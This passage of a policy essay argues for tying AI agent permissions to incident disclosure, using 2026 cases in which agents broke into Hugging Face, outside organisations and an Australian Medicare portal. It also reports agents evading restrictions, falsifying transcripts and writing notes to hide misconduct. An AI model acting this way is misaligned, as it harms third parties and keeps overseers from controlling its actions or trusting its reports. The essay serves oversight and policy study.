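The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Even when a transcript is accurate, a reviewer who finds a bad action in it still has to work out why the model did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, and then a simple fix may be enough. But a model that meant to subvert its developer would find a way around that fix.

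### When is silence bad news?

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller who can cheaply prove a product's quality may have to disclose it. Suppose five AI developers have serious incident rates of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 per 10,000 tasks. Each knows its own rate and can publish it with an auditor's confirmation. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every developer has the average rate of 2. The developers with rates of 0 and 1 are better than that, so they publish. Customers then assume an average of 3 for the remaining developers, so the developer with a rate of 2 publishes too. The average for the last two is 3.5, so the developer with a rate of 3 also publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 4.

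In theory, these companies will publish without a law forcing them to if publishing costs little, the figures can be verified, and customers know that each developer has a figure to publish. Customers must also be suspicious enough of developers that don't publish. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of silence, and that those with bad news withheld it more often than the theory predicts.

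Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument can fail if the audience doesn't know whether the seller has any information. Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each rate, and only one in each pair has counted its incidents. The five that haven't counted have to stay silent. If the developers that know their rates are 3 and 4 also say nothing, the average rate among the silent companies is

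(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 7 ≈ 2.4.

The developer with a rate of 3 now looks better if it keeps quiet, because customers can't distinguish it from companies that haven't checked. This also gives developers a reason not to check.

Anthropic said nothing between April and July 2026 about the break-ins by its models because it hadn't found them. It had the transcripts but hadn't checked them properly. OpenAI had less excuse in what it calls the wiki incident. In early September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*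 cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

Outsiders couldn't have told these two silences apart. If developers had to review their systems' conduct regularly and have an auditor confirm how many runs they had checked, outsiders would learn much more from silence. The auditor could confirm the number without publishing anything from the transcripts.

### Four cases from 2026

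Most of the facts in this table come from the two companies' own accounts. The facts about the Australian case come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on government emails and texts.

| Case | What the AI was allowed to do | What happened | When outsiders learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Work alone for very long periods, in limited internal use | It got around restrictions, once to publish results it should have shared only internally | 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI had restored access | OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures and began monitoring whole tasks |
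| Hugging Face attack | Try hacking tests with reduced safeguards, but no internet access or contact between agents | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training, tightened isolation and made monitoring compulsory for its stronger models |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Try hacking exercises that Anthropic believed were offline, without the usual safeguards | Claude models broke into three organisations, the first in April | Anthropic began contacting the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Anthropic halted its cyber tests and planned more checks on transcripts and testing partners |
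| Australian Medicare portal | Research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards | An agent got into a statistics portal on 19 June and saw non-public data, but apparently no patient records | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review |

OpenAI handled its long-running model in a sensible order. It gave the model limited access, watched it, paused it when it misbehaved, and tried the new safeguards on a small set of earlier tasks before restoring access. The safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. But OpenAI made all these judgements itself and published them afterwards. It also didn't say how many runs it had observed since restoring access, so readers couldn't calculate even a 3/n bound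 on the rate of serious evasion.

The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for recording near misses. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Publishing the May events might not have prevented the attack, but anyone who had to approve wider permissions or a restart should have known about them.

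According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it when it first announced the intrusion. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning had not been running during the tests involved.

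METR couldn't answer the questions that matter most when deciding what to let an AI do next. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could therefore explain what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not why nobody had stopped them sooner. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that outside investigators also find out whether training had encouraged the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take months and suggested using narrower investigations to establish the basic facts first.

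Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began its own review, and by the following day it had found all three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, and they might never have learned of it if OpenAI had kept quiet. Disclosure can therefore protect people the developer has never dealt with, but the developer has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to publish.

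The models were told during Anthropic's tests that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. One model stopping late in one run is too little evidence for giving its successor more freedom.

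The Australian case is the hardest to defend. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and then wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts". Some delay was understandable, because the company was reviewing billions of runs. But it could have sent a provisional warning, and the agency confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. The government was slow too, taking almost 36 hours to notice the message and nine days to inform the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had made contact, and the taskforce is to consider whether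 anyone committed a crime.

### OpenAI's reporting timetable

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports on six further incidents. Any employee can now ask the company to investigate a case and make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party. An incident like the Medicare breach could therefore have no deadline, even though an outside victim has the most urgent need for a warning.

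OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had discovered some of the six newly reported incidents on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, but did not disclose them for another 114 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

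OpenAI warned that the six reports don't show how often its models misbehave. But it did give rates for one problem, in which models wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes or misconduct. It found this in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Comparing these rates is more informative than reading a collection of anecdotes, provided the monitoring worked equally well for both models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, but nobody knows how many runs they came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

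The framework is voluntary, and existing laws may not make up for that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that thousands of posts on an old wiki don't clearly fit either category.

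### Risk Reports and safety cases

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a decision about permissions, because they weigh the benefits of its models against the risks. But the company could widen a model's permissions the day after a report appears, months before the next is due. A report can also include only what the company has found, so no Risk Report written before late July could have mentioned the April break-in. The reports would be more useful if each one stated how many runs the company examined, under which permissions, and what it found.

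OpenAI has proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing to train a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the operator, so if OpenAI couldn't make a convincing case for the next stage of training, it would have to wait, even if nobody had proved the model was dangerous.

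A developer could argue that its model isn't capable of causing serious harm, that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. A clean track record mainly supports the last claim, and does so fairly weakly if the model's permissions are about to change. Outsiders can test the second claim more directly by attacking the safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is useful to know, but OpenAI made the assessment in hindsight, for a kind of misconduct it already understood.

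A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company eager to resume an expensive training run could easily make the same mistake. Someone outside the company should therefore review its safety case, with access to records of any incidents that count against it.

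OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already allows the company's risk assessments to draw on investigations of serious incidents "if applicable". A developer that wanted to bind itself could make this compulsory whenever it widens an AI's permissions.

### Rules that tie permissions to disclosure

A workable policy could have five rules:

1. Before widening permissions, the developer publishes the system's record under its existing ones. This includes the number of runs, how many it examined, what safeguards were active, and every serious incident or near miss.
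2. It adds new permissions in small steps, with close monitoring, and starts a new count for each one.
3. It warns anyone affected within 72 hours of finding good evidence of an incident, and publishes a summary within 30 days unless an outside body agrees to a delay.
4. After a serious incident, the system goes back to its earlier permissions until someone outside the team responsible has reviewed the cause.
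5. An auditor checks a random sample of runs and confirms the published totals.

Anthropic would have roughly met the 72-hour limit for the two organisations it could reach, since it identified the incidents on a Friday and contacted them the following Monday. OpenAI would have missed it by almost four weeks in Australia. A provisional warning needn't identify the cause or describe how the agent got in. The public summary could give the outcome, the permissions and the dates without describing methods of intrusion either.

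Developers could still make the record look better by adding thousands of easy tasks, so they should report results separately for difficult and impossible tasks, and for tasks that use the new permission. They might also avoid looking for incidents so that the 72 hours never begin. The auditor's sample would help, and a regulator could count the 72 hours from when the company should have noticed a problem, even if it didn't. The exact limits matter less than setting them before a particular launch makes them inconvenient.

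Full publication won't always be reasonable. If an incident reveals a weakness in a hospital's computers, the hospital needs time to repair it. If the details include a valuable training method, the developer could show them to an auditor and publish only the outcome. But a developer shouldn't delay publication to avoid embarrassment.

### Protecting developers that report promptly

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, health care and other safety-critical fields have formal systems for collecting data on accidents and near misses. The value of such systems became clear in American aviation in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but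 the TWA crew never heard about the incident.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine her or suspend her licence, even if it finds out about the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

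An AI version could work well for individual employees, but it couldn't hide a company's identity, because there are so few frontier developers. The FAA's separate programme for airlines would be a better model for companies. Under that programme, the FAA can waive a fine if an airline reports an unintentional violation before the agency discovers it, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting solution. An AI regulator could waive or reduce penalties for a developer that quickly reported an incident and allowed outsiders to check its remedy.

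In the invented example, suppose such a programme halves the loss from publishing an incident, from 40 units to 20. With three incidents a month, the developer gains 40 units if it widens permissions and publishes the incidents, but 70 if it widens them and keeps quiet. Adding an audit that raises the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.28 reduces the gain from silence to 16, which makes disclosure the developer's best option. The audit alone wouldn't persuade it to disclose, because without the programme, publishing would leave it 20 units worse off.

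Developers might take more risks if they could escape punishment by confessing, so the protection should cover only fines and similar penalties. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, and the system should lose its wider permissions during the investigation. A developer that reported late, concealed evidence or let the same failure happen again should get no protection.

Serious accidents need a different process. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and can demand evidence even if airlines or manufacturers object. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI limited METR's. A confidential report would have been a good way to deal with the message board in May. But by July, hundreds of agents had attacked another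 company, and an investigator should have been able to demand the records from both months.
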